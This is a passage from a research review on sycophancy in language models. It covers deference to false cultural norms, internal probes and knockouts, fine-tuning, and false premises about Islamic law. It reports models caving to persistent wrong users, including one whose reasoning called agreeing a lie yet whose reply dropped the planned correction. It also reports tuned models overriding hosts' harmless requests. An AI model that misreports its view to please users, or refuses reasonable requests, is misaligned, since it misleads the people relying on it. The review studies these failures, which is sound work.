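| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Testing GPT-5.4 or Grok only with opinionated users would make them seem immune to this kind of error. The difference between user and source was smaller for Qwen3.5-27B, the Qwen model in CultureLens, where the user's note had 85 per cent of the effect of the source's note.

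The two notes differ in confidence as well as speaker, since one says "pretty sure" and the other says "verified." Kumar and Chopra also ran a version that first named the speaker, either a verified expert source or the user, and then quoted the same words. In the three models they tested this way, a measure of how strongly a model prefers the wrong answer was still 20 to 50 points higher when the words were attributed to the expert source.

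Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the open-weight models for the difference between deferring to sources and agreeing with users. While a model reads, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and an endorsement shifts that list in a typical direction. They worked out one direction for sources and one for users, and removed each in turn while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. The two effects were also clearly separate in GPT-OSS, but less so in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users (by 37 points) about as much as removing the user direction did (34 points). So deference to sources and agreement with users overlap to some extent, but a developer can't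 assume that reducing one will reduce the other.

For customs, this matters most with retrieved documents. Suppose a user asks about presents in Jakarta and the assistant's search tool fetches a web page that gets the custom backwards. The page has a title and a site name and reads like a guide, the presentation that Llama, Gemma and Qwen resisted least. Arif and colleagues draw the same conclusion, although their prompts only mentioned a guide and didn't contain a fetched page. Kumar and Chopra put their note in a block formatted as a retrieved document. Removing the source direction lowered agreement with the wrong answer there too, by about 20 to 31 points, so the models seem to handle the document much like the one-line note.

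Neither study ran a live search, in which several pages might contradict one another. Real guides also seem more likely to omit a qualifier such as "generally" or describe outdated manners than to reverse a custom, and no one has measured how models treat those errors when they come with a source. Making models distrust all documents would be a poor remedy, because a good page can describe a custom that the model never learned. Kumar and Chopra recommend that future tests vary a claim's attribution and truth separately, which is necessary to measure how well models tell true claims from false ones for each type of source.

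### Credentials and tone

Evidence is mixed on whether users gain influence by claiming expertise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that models, including the Llama-3.1-8B used in CultureLens, defer to a user's stated opinion. Describing the user as beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate of sycophancy by no more than 4.4 per cent.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, object that those labels described skill ("able to work independently on common tasks"), not institutional standing. When they attributed wrong answers on medical questions to people such as a board-certified physician, models' accuracy fell further the more professional authority the person had. They also suspect that models discount "I am a professor" because anyone can type it, whereas a third party's credentials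 sound like a report.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) did find an effect of first-person expertise. Users objected to a model's answers to economics questions neutrally, assertively or as an expert in the field, and models generally yielded more often to the expert. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, the expert objection increased yielding regardless of how uncertain the model was. In GPT-5.4, it only made yielding rise more steeply as the model became less sure of its answer. GPT-5.4's pattern is closer to what the formula above recommends, since a model with a low q has more reason to yield. If the same pattern held for customs, self-described experts would have the most influence on advice about little-documented communities, where their mistakes are also hardest to catch.

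People can also sound like experts without claiming to be. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, 2026) independently varied users' credentials and their *register*, meaning how formal and educated their language is. It tested open-weight models on false claims from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Some of the models deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to an explicit claim of expertise. The study didn't use claims about customs, but if the same holds for them, "It is customary in Indonesia to unwrap a gift upon receipt" would be more persuasive than "ppl in indonesia just open gifts right away". An Indonesian who writes plain English as a third language could then have less influence over a model than a fluent visitor who is wrong.

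### The language of the prompt

Many people will ask an assistant about a country in that country's own language. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, atheism, feminism and climate change and translated them into five languages besides English. They presented each opinion as what "one of my friends thinks" and asked three models for their stance. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45 per cent of the opinions in Arabic, 18 per cent in English and 10 per cent in Portuguese. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 21 per cent in Arabic and 3 per cent in English. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed most often in French, at 43 per cent, and least often in Portuguese, at 2 per cent.

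These differences are large, but they may not measure sycophancy. The study didn't pair each opinion with its opposite, so a model that agreed more in Arabic could have been more sycophantic or could have reproduced views common in Arabic text. Most of the opinions also concern questions with no correct answer. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) covers six models, 38 languages and 1.1 million test instances. It reports that sycophancy rates depend consistently on a language's resource tier, which is roughly how much training text the language has.

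In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) tried to separate the effects of a prompt's language and its cultural setting by giving four open-weight models prompts in English, in literal Hindi translation, and in Hindi adapted to an Indian setting. Sattigeri attributes the difference between the English and Hindi results mainly to the cultural adaptation. However, each version had only 50 prompts, so a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. If the finding holds up, a model may be more agreeable when a conversation is about Indian life than when it is merely in Hindi. This would matter for claims about customs, which are nearly always about life in a particular place.

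Eriksson and colleagues found that models predict local norms slightly better in the local language. When a user writes in Indonesian, a model might be slightly more accurate about Indonesian norms but also more likely to agree with the user. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for false claims about norms.

### Users who say they belong to the culture

Citing one's own background, as in "I grew up in Jakarta, and we open presents straight away", is probably one of the most common ways to back up a claim about a custom. No published test appears to have added such a sentence to genuine and false norms and measured the change in a model's advice. CultureLens covers a similar subject, but its prompts don't identify the speaker. Arif and colleagues write that when users describe their own custom without naming the country, models disbelieve them in about a third of cases. But the models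 in those cases saw only the norm, with nothing to indicate that it was anyone's own custom.

The nearest substitute for a cultural insider is the domain expert in Kumar and Chopra's trivia test. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 practically ignored that user while following the verified source. If they treat insiders the same way, they will give less weight to an Indonesian who corrects them about Indonesia than to an anonymous guide. But models may well respond differently to someone who grew up in Jakarta, since that is a specific and believable reason to know the city's manners, whereas expertise in general trivia is an odd thing to claim.

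Models should probably give some weight to a user's claim to be an insider. A model that is 75 per cent confident should defer to an honest insider who is right 90 per cent of the time, like the better informant in Romney and colleagues' example. But a model can't check that the user is honest, and an insider may know one family or district better than the country as a whole.

Models may also guess where a user comes from based on a name, a dialect or a stored profile. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine frontier models personal context about the user in tasks involving advice, moral judgement and debate. The context made the models more emotionally supportive, but its effect on whether they kept an independent view depended on the role they were playing. The context covered information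 such as the user's personality and preferences, so it remains unknown whether a user's apparent nationality affects how readily models accept claims about that nation's customs.

CultureLens could easily be adapted to test the effect of the speaker. Each genuine norm and its reversal would appear with no speaker and attributed to a recent visitor, to someone raised in the country and to someone raised in a neighbouring one. If attributing claims to someone raised in the country increased the model's acceptance of genuine and false norms equally, the model would be responding to the speaker alone. If it increased acceptance mainly for customs the model doesn't know well, that would look more like good judgement.

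### Users who keep disagreeing

All of these tests apply pressure once or twice, but a real user who thinks the assistant is wrong can keep arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to play a mistaken user who never gives in and answers each reply with a new one-sentence argument, for up to 25 turns. The conversations started from 100 questions with a false factual premise and 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype. A model *collapsed* when it asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of conversations that had ended in collapse.

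| | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never followed Kumar and Chopra's verified source, but it was the least steady of the four models under persistent argument. Few users will argue 25 times about a present, so the five-turn results are probably more relevant. Those results are already high for false facts, though they include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions where the model didn't state the right answer to begin with.

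Long conversations also give the judge, again Claude Sonnet 5, more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly declared a collapse in 1 per cent of turns, 22 per cent of conversations would end that way within 25 turns even if the model never gave in. False alarms are probably rarer than that, at least while a model's answers are firm, because there were none in the first five turns of GPT-5.6 Terra's 100 stereotype conversations. False alarms could still explain part of the lowest rates in the table, but not the rates above 50 per cent.

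The models often gave in while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. One simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and held out for 11 turns, then agreed with the user. Its reasoning at that point described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Across the four models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the cases of giving in that Tang and colleagues could examine.

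The model's position weakened most often in turns that used an emotional appeal (44 per cent), compared with 26 per cent for appeals to credibility, 22 per cent for plain disagreement and 20 per cent for faulty logic. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals more when the model's position was already weakening. Still, arguments about customs invite such appeals, since a user can easily take a correction as an insult to their family.

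Collapse is a stricter standard than adoption. In one of the stereotype conversations, a model declined to endorse a slur about a country's people but advised the traveller to act as though it were true. Tang and colleagues recorded such advice separately and didn't count this as a collapse. If the claim had been a false norm, the answer would count as adopting it, because the advice followed the claim. The simulated user is also always wrong, so a model that never changed its position would get a perfect score. When the claim is about a custom, a user who keeps objecting may have grown up in the country and be right, so a fair test would need to include such users.

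## What happens inside a model that follows a false norm, and what training changes

Llama, Gemma and Qwen often give good advice about a country until a false norm appears in the prompt. Their answers alone don't show how the norm displaces that advice. Because all three are open-weight, Arif and colleagues could record and alter the models' internal states, then retrain the models to see what changed.

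### Probes, knockout and erasure

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and stores a long list of numbers for each one, called its *state*. A series of layers then updates these states. Llama has 32 layers, Gemma has 48 and Qwen has 64. In Llama and Gemma, information moves between tokens through *attention*, which updates each token's state using information from the tokens before it. The model computes the first word of its answer from the state of the prompt's last token.

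A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from a state by multiplying each number in the state by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known outcomes, then test the formula on new ones. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), which uses probes to look for sycophancy, treats high accuracy as a sign that the state contains information that predicts the behaviour. The model may not use that information.

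Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model resisted a false norm than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

The other two methods are experiments, so they can show causes. *Attention knockout* leaves the prompt unchanged but stops the answer from drawing on chosen words, such as those in the norm, in chosen layers. *Erasure* overwrites the states of the norm's tokens after a chosen layer with an average taken from the description of the situation. This removes the norm from those tokens in later layers, but other tokens keep whatever they had already copied from it. Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so Arif and colleagues used only erasure on it.

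### Predicting resistance before the answer begins

Arif and colleagues first tested whether the model's state at the end of the prompt already indicates if it will resist. They trained probes on some records and tested them on others, and compared cases only within the same country so that a probe couldn't succeed by spotting countries where resistance is common. The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of input.

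| What the probe was given | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words of the full prompt, without the model | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| The state after the country and no norm | 0.622 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| The state after the false norm and no country | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.844 |
| The state after the country and the false norm | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.917 |

The last row shows that much of the outcome is determined before the model starts writing. The probe's scores hardly change (0.779, 0.831 and 0.915) on records that the model answers correctly from the country alone, so the probe is detecting more than whether the model knows the custom. About two thirds of its advantage over the words-only version appears before the prompt names a country. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how the model processes the sentence, and less on how the sentence fits the country.

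Probes trained on genuine norms to predict whether the model will follow them also work on false norms, with average AUROCs of 0.742, 0.787 and 0.879. The models seem to have an internal signal for following a stated norm that is partly shared between true and false norms.

Predicting resistance is much easier than controlling it. Arif and colleagues found a single component of Qwen's internal state that predicted resistance with an AUROC of at least 0.83. Switching it off during 200 answers left the resistance rate at 46.2 per cent, and switching it on raised the rate only to 49.5 per cent. The component probably reflects a decision that the model makes elsewhere.

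Models that reason at length before answering may not become committed to a sycophantic answer so early. In the reasoning models that *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined, probes at the end of the prompt predicted sycophancy with only 55 to 68 per cent accuracy, which rose by 8 to 18 points as the reasoning went on. Accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but the rise suggests that these models could still move towards or away from sycophancy while reasoning.

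### Where the norm enters the answer

Knockout and erasure locate the layers where the norm takes effect. An earlier trial on separate records had pointed to the middle layers, 12 to 15 in Llama and 18 to 23 in Gemma. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the false norm, from 400 records for Llama and Gemma and 200 for Qwen.

| Intervention | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
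| None | 18.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Norm blocked in all layers | 58.0 | 66.5 | – |
| Norm blocked in the middle band only | 47.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Norm erased before the band | 61.0 | 68.2 | 76.5 |
| Norm erased after the band | 26.2 | 21.8 | 54.5 |

Blocking four middle layers of Llama's 32 had 73 per cent of the effect of blocking all of them, and blocking six middle layers of Gemma's 48 had 86 per cent. Blocking the same number of later layers made almost no difference. Erasing the norm after the middle band had little effect because most of the information used in the answer had already reached it. For Qwen, "before" and "after" refer to layers 24 and 36, and the norm takes effect later and more gradually in that model.

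When Arif and colleagues erased genuine norms layer by layer, the effect faded at the same depths as it had for false ones. The models therefore process true and false norms the same way. Blocking the sentence that names the country lowered resistance by only 1.8 points in Llama and 4.2 in Gemma, further evidence that these two models hardly check the norm against the country.

The route closely resembles the one ordinary opinions take. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that Llama-3.1-8B, the same Llama as in CultureLens, answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They copied the model's state from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the right answer. As a control, they swapped the letters on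 two answer options, which changes the correct letter without introducing an opinion. The opinion had an effect from around layer 12, the first layer of Llama's norm band, while the control had one only from layer 17, where the model settles on an answer.

*When Truth Is Overridden* had put the turning point in the same model at about layer 19. It tracked the model's preference by converting each layer's state into a prediction of the next word, which detects information only once it has the form of an answer. Both findings can therefore be right if the opinion arrives around layer 12 and becomes visible as a preference several layers later.

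Each layer's attention is divided among several parallel *heads*. Blocking the norm in eight of the 128 heads in Llama's band raised resistance by 28.5 points, nearly as much as blocking it across the whole band (29.0). In Gemma, the eight most influential heads accounted for only 9.2 of 44.8 points. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a few heads carry the user's opinion in Llama and that more do so in an earlier Gemma model. Switching off Llama's opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Nobody seems to have checked whether the opinion heads and the norm heads are the same.

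Where sycophancy arises in a model matters to anyone who wants to retrain only part of it. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes reducing sycophancy by retraining a small number of neurons in later layers, and acknowledges that this could miss information encoded earlier. A repair that targets the influence of a user's stated opinion could also miss other kinds of pressure. Chen and colleagues found that "Are you sure?", which doesn't suggest an answer, acts through different attention heads than a stated opinion does.

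### Knowledge that the norm overrides

Arif and colleagues split the records by whether the model gave good advice when told only the country, to separate missing knowledge from overridden knowledge. The figures are again percentages of answers that resisted the false norm.

| Intervention | Llama, right from country | Llama, wrong from country | Gemma, right from country | Gemma, wrong from country |
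|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 7.3 | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Norm blocked in the middle band | 66.0 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Norm blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 13.9 | 85.7 | 25.8 |

Blocking the norm restored good advice where the model could already give it, but had little effect elsewhere. In Qwen, erasing the norm before the band raised resistance from 53.3 to 93.4 per cent on the records that the model answered correctly from the country. Arif and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in how the models balance a stated norm against their existing knowledge, so training them on more customs wouldn't fix it.

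The conclusion seems right, but the most striking figures, from blocking the norm in every layer, add little to it. This blocking leaves the model with nearly the same information as a prompt without the norm, and Arif and colleagues had selected these records because the model answered that shorter prompt correctly, so a result close to 100 per cent was to be expected. The main evidence that the models had the knowledge is that they gave the right answer without the norm and usually a wrong one with it. The middle-band figures are more informative, because the norm could still affect the answer through every other layer, yet the answer mostly didn't follow it.

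Some of the restored answers may also not reflect knowledge. Llama often gives good advice without being told the country, so some of its right answers are general habits that happen to fit. Of the 75 countries, naming the United States changed the models' states the least, which suggests that their default is roughly American. But habit can't explain everything, because in all three models the odds of resistance were more than three times as high when the model answered correctly from the country alone, with several other features of a record held constant, including whether the default answer was right.

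None of these interventions shows what the model does with its knowledge of the real custom when the prompt contains the false norm. It might weigh the custom against the norm and favour the norm, or it might never retrieve the custom. Ordinary users can't block a sentence inside the model, and a developer who blocked every stated norm would also block the true ones.

### The conflict signal

Arif and colleagues also looked for a sign that a model registers the mismatch between a norm and a country. They took the model's state after four prompts: with neither, with only the country, with only the norm, and with both. From these they calculated

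interaction = both − country − norm + neither

Suppose one number in the state is 2 without the country or the norm, 5 with only the country and 3 with only the norm. If the two effects added up, the number with both would be 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. If it is actually 9, the interaction is the extra 3, which arises only when the country and the norm appear together. Arif and colleagues calculated the interaction for genuine and for false norms and found the direction in which the two differ on average. A record's *conflict signal* is how far its interaction lies in that direction.

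In early layers, the interactions for genuine and false norms were almost identical. They diverged in the middle layers of all three models, so each model represents some difference between them. But the signal predicted resistance only slightly better than chance in Llama and Gemma (AUROC 0.575 in both), compared with 0.731 in Qwen. Resistance was also higher for countries with a stronger average signal, with a correlation of 0.77 in Qwen but only about 0.3 in the others. This fits Qwen's better discrimination in the main test. Since the signal uses a single direction in each layer, it may miss other ways in which Llama and Gemma represent the conflict.

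### Training with and without false norms

If more knowledge wouldn't help, training a model only on correct customs should not fix the failure. Arif and colleagues tested this by *fine-tuning* the models, or training them further on a small set of examples. They used 5,984 records from 67 countries and held out eight more countries, including Egypt, Indonesia and Japan, to test whether the effects carried over to countries outside the training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the example answers that the models were trained to imitate.

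One version of each model was trained only on prompts that named the country. A second version was also trained on prompts with values, genuine norms and contradictory norms. When the norm was false, the target answer corrected it before giving the right advice. The table shows the percentage of free-form answers that matched the documented norm. The last column covers countries held out of training, and the others cover new records from the training countries.

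| | Country only | Genuine norm added | Contradictory norm added | Contradictory norm, held-out countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Llama, tuned on countries | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama, tuned on norms too | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Gemma, untuned | 63.9 | 93.5 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| Gemma, tuned on countries | 73.9 | 99.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemma, tuned on norms too | 71.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
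| Qwen, untuned | 73.7 | 95.2 | 40.8 | 47.3 |
| Qwen, tuned on countries | 78.2 | 100.0 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| Qwen, tuned on norms too | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 | 93.4 |

Training only on correct answers made the models better informed but also easier to mislead. Resistance to false norms fell to 5.7, 4.0 and 15.3 per cent, while acceptance of genuine norms rose to almost 100 per cent. A benchmark without false norms would have shown improvement on every measure. Arif and colleagues think the models learned to follow whatever the prompt states. None of these training prompts contained a false claim, so the models never saw one corrected.

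Adding the norms to the training raised resistance to 85.4, 87.6 and 92.4 per cent, and resistance was about the same for countries not included in the training. The models must have learned a general way of handling stated norms, since facts about the training countries wouldn't transfer to other countries.

Training lowered accuracy under genuine norms by 5 to 6 points, leaving it 10 to 13 points below that of the versions tuned only on countries. The drop may be mainly on customs that the model doesn't know. If the tuned Llama kept every answer that it gets right from the country alone, it would accept only 56 per cent of the genuine norms that it needs to be told, compared with about 85 per cent before training. The study doesn't report the actual figure.

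Whether the tuning is worthwhile depends on how often users state genuine norms. The training data paired each record containing a genuine norm with one containing a false norm. But if more than about 91 to 93 per cent of the norms in real prompts are genuine, the tuned models would give fewer good answers overall than the untuned ones, because their small losses on genuine norms would outweigh their large gains on the few false ones.

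### Checking norms or distrusting them

The tuned Llama must be telling many genuine norms from false ones, since it gave good advice 86.9 per cent of the time with genuine norms and 85.4 per cent with false ones. These scores rule out the simplest ways of resisting false norms without checking them, which are to ignore every stated norm or to contradict every one. If the model ignored them all, it would score about 70 per cent with either kind, as it does when given only the country. If it contradicted them all, it would nearly always fail on the genuine ones.

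Surprisingly, the tuned Llama gave good advice 15 points more often when the prompt included a false norm than when it included no norm. One likely reason is that advice based on the country alone often leaves out the behaviour in question. Even a false statement about opening presents narrows the topic to when to open them, so the model only has to judge whether the statement is right.

It is harder to tell what the model uses to make that judgement. Arif and colleagues also tested the tuned Llama on prompts that didn't name a country. For prompts that did, the table combines the results for held-out countries with those for the other countries.

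| | No norm | Genuine norm | Contradictory norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, country named | 59.2 | 92.6 | 17.2 |
| Untuned, no country | 43.1 | 77.0 | 28.3 |
| Tuned on norms too, country named | 69.3 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| Tuned on norms too, no country | 63.6 | 80.0 | 80.4 |

When the prompt named no country, the tuned Llama still sided with the documented norm about 80 per cent of the time, whichever version of the norm it was given. Naming the country raised this by only 5 or 6 points, so most of what the model learned doesn't depend on comparing the norm with a country.

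The model probably relies on the norm and the situation. Some situations may reveal the region through a food or a ritual. The sentences may also differ in style, since the genuine ones come from the Cultural Atlas and DeepSeek invented the reversals. The model may also have learned to trust unusual customs and doubt ordinary Western ones, since the reversals in CultureLens often match Western habits. That rule would work well on CultureLens but fail on an invented custom such as tapping a present three times, which is both unusual and false. A classifier given only the wording of the norms would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

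The conflict signal gives some evidence on the other side. Before training, it distinguished false norms from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.69 in Llama, 0.67 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. Training on countries alone raised this only to 0.73, 0.72 and 0.87, whereas training on norms raised it to 0.95, 0.94 and 0.98. Since the calculation subtracts the effect of the norm by itself, the increase suggests that the tuned models combine the norm with the country differently when the norm is false. But the combined effect of the country and the norm could differ from the sum of their separate effects for other reasons, such as a model reacting less to the country once a sentence looks suspicious. Arif and colleagues accept that the signal doesn't prove that a model checks the norm against the country.

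The tuned models also gave stated norms less weight, as measured by how far erasing the norm shifts a model's preference between the right answer and the wrong one. In Llama, training reduced this shift by 44 per cent for false norms and 23 per cent for genuine ones. The reductions were 45 and 12 per cent in Qwen, and 64 and 56 per cent in Gemma. Gemma therefore seems to have learned to discount stated norms fairly generally, while Llama and Qwen became more selective. These figures are rough because fine-tuning also changes the scale of the measure.

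The clearest sign of overreaction came from personal requests, where the tuned models had learned to correct departures from a custom even when nobody had said anything false about it. Suppose a host in Japan, where people take off their shoes indoors, asks a dinner guest to keep them on this evening. The request makes no claim about Japanese customs, and the considerate thing is to go along with it. Arif and colleagues replaced the false norms with 500 such requests. The untuned Llama recommended doing as asked in 74.9 per cent of its answers, but the version tuned on norms did so in only 25.6 per cent. The rate fell from 83.7 to 36.0 per cent for Gemma and from 84.1 to 21.0 per cent for Qwen.

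Adding requests to Llama's training raised the rate to 100 per cent, and nearly all of those answers also mentioned the usual custom. Acceptance of genuine norms recovered to about 90 per cent. Resistance to false norms dropped by only about three points when the prompt named the country, but from 80.4 to 66.6 per cent when it didn't. The perfect score calls for caution because the requests were all genuine and similar in form. The model may have learned to obey any sentence in which somebody "has asked" for something, and nobody tested it on a false custom presented as a request.

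### Training against sycophancy on other subjects

Part of the deference may come from how companies train their assistants. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highly rated answers the model could already produce. It proposes a constraint that prevents the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before RLHF, while keeping it as close as possible to the model that RLHF would otherwise produce. Answers about customs may be especially prone to this problem, since few raters could tell that an answer about Indonesian presents is wrong if it agrees with the user. CultureLens doesn't compare models before and after RLHF, so its results can't show how much RLHF contributes.

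The side effects that Arif and colleagues found also appear in work on ordinary facts. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user hesitantly suggest the right answer. Models that had simply learned to be sceptical often rejected the correction. With the paper's own method, which rewards better reasoning, Qwen accepted 79.6 per cent of the corrections and Mistral 64.8 per cent, more than with the other methods tested. LLaMA2 accepted 72.1 per cent, slightly less than the 75.2 per cent it accepted when simply prompted to reason step by step, but that prompting did little to reduce sycophancy.

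Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that developers should aim for selectivity, meaning that a model stops giving in to unsupported objections but still changes its answer when the user supplies evidence. They tried to achieve this by directly adjusting models' internal states, but the gains were modest and varied between models.

More space to answer may help a model be selective. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models can't finish their reasoning, giving in to a wrong user and accepting a right one behave like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. With enough room to reason, the two separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. If this holds for customs, models that reason before they answer might lose less performance under genuine norms. Arif and colleagues' training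 examples didn't teach models to reason first, since each answer to a false norm opened with the correction.

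## Claims that a religion permits something

Religious rules are often better documented than customs, since for many customs a checker's best source is a few lines in a reference work. For a religious rule, the checker may be able to consult a scripture and centuries of legal writing in which named scholars argue over what it allows. So when a user falsely claims that a religion permits something, the checker can sometimes say exactly what is wrong with the claim.

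Islam is the main case here because researchers have built several tests around it. The case also has practical importance because millions of Muslims now turn to language models for religious guidance, according to *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026).

### What a claim about Islam can be checked against

The Quran has 114 chapters and 6,236 verses. Muslims everywhere recognise the same text, so anyone can check whether a quoted verse exists, but it is usually harder to determine what the verse permits.

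The other main source is the hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. Each has a chain of narrators, saying who heard it from whom, and the report itself. In *The Prophet said so!*, Fawzi, Ross and Magdy (2024) describe how the early compilers judged a chain by whether its narrators were trustworthy, had good memories and were likely to have met one another. Scholars sort hadith into four grades:

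- *Authentic:* there is strong evidence that it goes back to the Prophet.
- *Good:* the evidence is weaker but still acceptable.
- *Weak:* there is no good evidence that it goes back to him.
- *Fabricated:* there is strong evidence that it doesn't.

The difference between a "weak" hadith and a "fabricated" one corresponds to the difference between a custom that nobody has recorded and one that the record contradicts. A checker has to guess which kind of custom a claim describes, but hadith scholars have often recorded whether a hadith is weak or fabricated.

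Looking up a hadith is harder than looking up a verse. Muslims are allowed to paraphrase hadith, and Fawzi and colleagues cite an estimate of around 30,000 authentic hadith in hundreds of thousands of variants. Failing to find a user's exact wording is therefore only weak evidence that the hadith isn't authentic.

Users can also quote an authentic hadith to support a false claim that Islam permits something. In one hadith, the Prophet told believers to help a brother whether he is the oppressor or the oppressed. When his listeners asked how they could help an oppressor, he said to stop him from oppressing others. A user who accurately quotes only the first part as permission to help a friend cheat someone reverses the rule.

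Muslims also follow different schools of law. In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) explain that the four main Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) count as equally valid but sometimes reach different rulings. The Maliki school recommends saying the five daily prayers in congregation, the Hanbali school requires it of each individual, and the Shafi'i school makes it a communal obligation, which enough people can fulfil on behalf of the rest. The claim "Islam only recommends praying in congregation" is therefore hard to mark true or false unless it names a school, such as the Maliki.

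### False premises about Islamic law

IslamicLegalBench has 718 questions drawn from 38 legal works written over 1,200 years. The works come from seven schools: the four above, the smaller Zahiri school and two Shia traditions. A specialist in Islamic law read the works and wrote the source questions. The researchers tested nine models on the finished set and used another model, OpenAI's o3, to grade their answers against reference answers.

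Fifty-one of the questions contain a false premise, and in 45 of them the error is about a book. Fifteen assign the book to the wrong school, fifteen to the wrong author and fifteen to the wrong century. For example, one question asks what is typically Maliki about how a famous work organises its material, but the work is Hanafi.

Only the remaining six misstate a legal rule. In one, the premise is that a marriage contract is invalid unless four free, adult, sane Muslim men witness it, and the question is what happens if only three are present. According to the book, two such men are enough, or one man and two women. If a model answers that the marriage is invalid, it repeats the error and might lead a couple to think they aren't married.

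So the benchmark mostly tests whether a model knows facts about books, such as who wrote them. That is relevant to misattributed norms, but a user is much more likely to be wrong about what Islam allows than about who wrote an eleventh-century manual. As with ScopeBench, the questions have no counterparts with true premises, so a model that disputed every premise would get a perfect score.

The next table gives the results when the prompt included a few worked examples. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the lowest score each model could have had on 101 plain questions about the school, author or century of a book.

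| | False premises accepted (%) | Plain questions about books answered correctly (%, at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 82 |
| Grok-4 | 25 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 55 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47 | 43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86 | 34 |

Elmahjub and colleagues write that six of the nine models accepted more than 40 per cent of the false premises, but their table shows five. The rates are imprecise because there were only 51 questions, but the models at the top and bottom of the table differ by far too much for chance to explain. Most of these models now have successors.

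The worked examples seem to have made the results slightly worse, raising average acceptance from 37.3 to 40.7 per cent. That is 16 more acceptances in 459 answers, and Grok-4 alone accounted for seven, so the increase may not mean much.

### Whether more knowledge is the remedy

Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that developers should train models on far more Islamic legal writing, because prompting can't supply knowledge that a model never learned. Their main evidence on false premises is a correlation of −0.87 between how often a model accepted false premises and its overall benchmark score.

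The overall score includes the false-premise questions, which slightly raises that correlation. But they carry only about 8 per cent of the score's weight, and a rough calculation suggests that removing them would weaken the correlation by about 0.04. The bigger problem is that, among the nine models, those that know more Islamic law also tend to be larger or to have had more training in how to deal with users' mistakes. Nobody trained a model on the legal texts to see whether it then accepted fewer false premises.

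The plain questions allow a closer look. The paper pools them with the false-premise questions about books, but it is possible to work out a minimum. DeepSeek R1 got 92 of the 146 pooled questions right. It challenged only 20 false premises in the whole benchmark, so at least 72 of its right answers, or 71 per cent, must have been to the 101 plain questions. (This assumes that accepting a false premise never counted as correct.)

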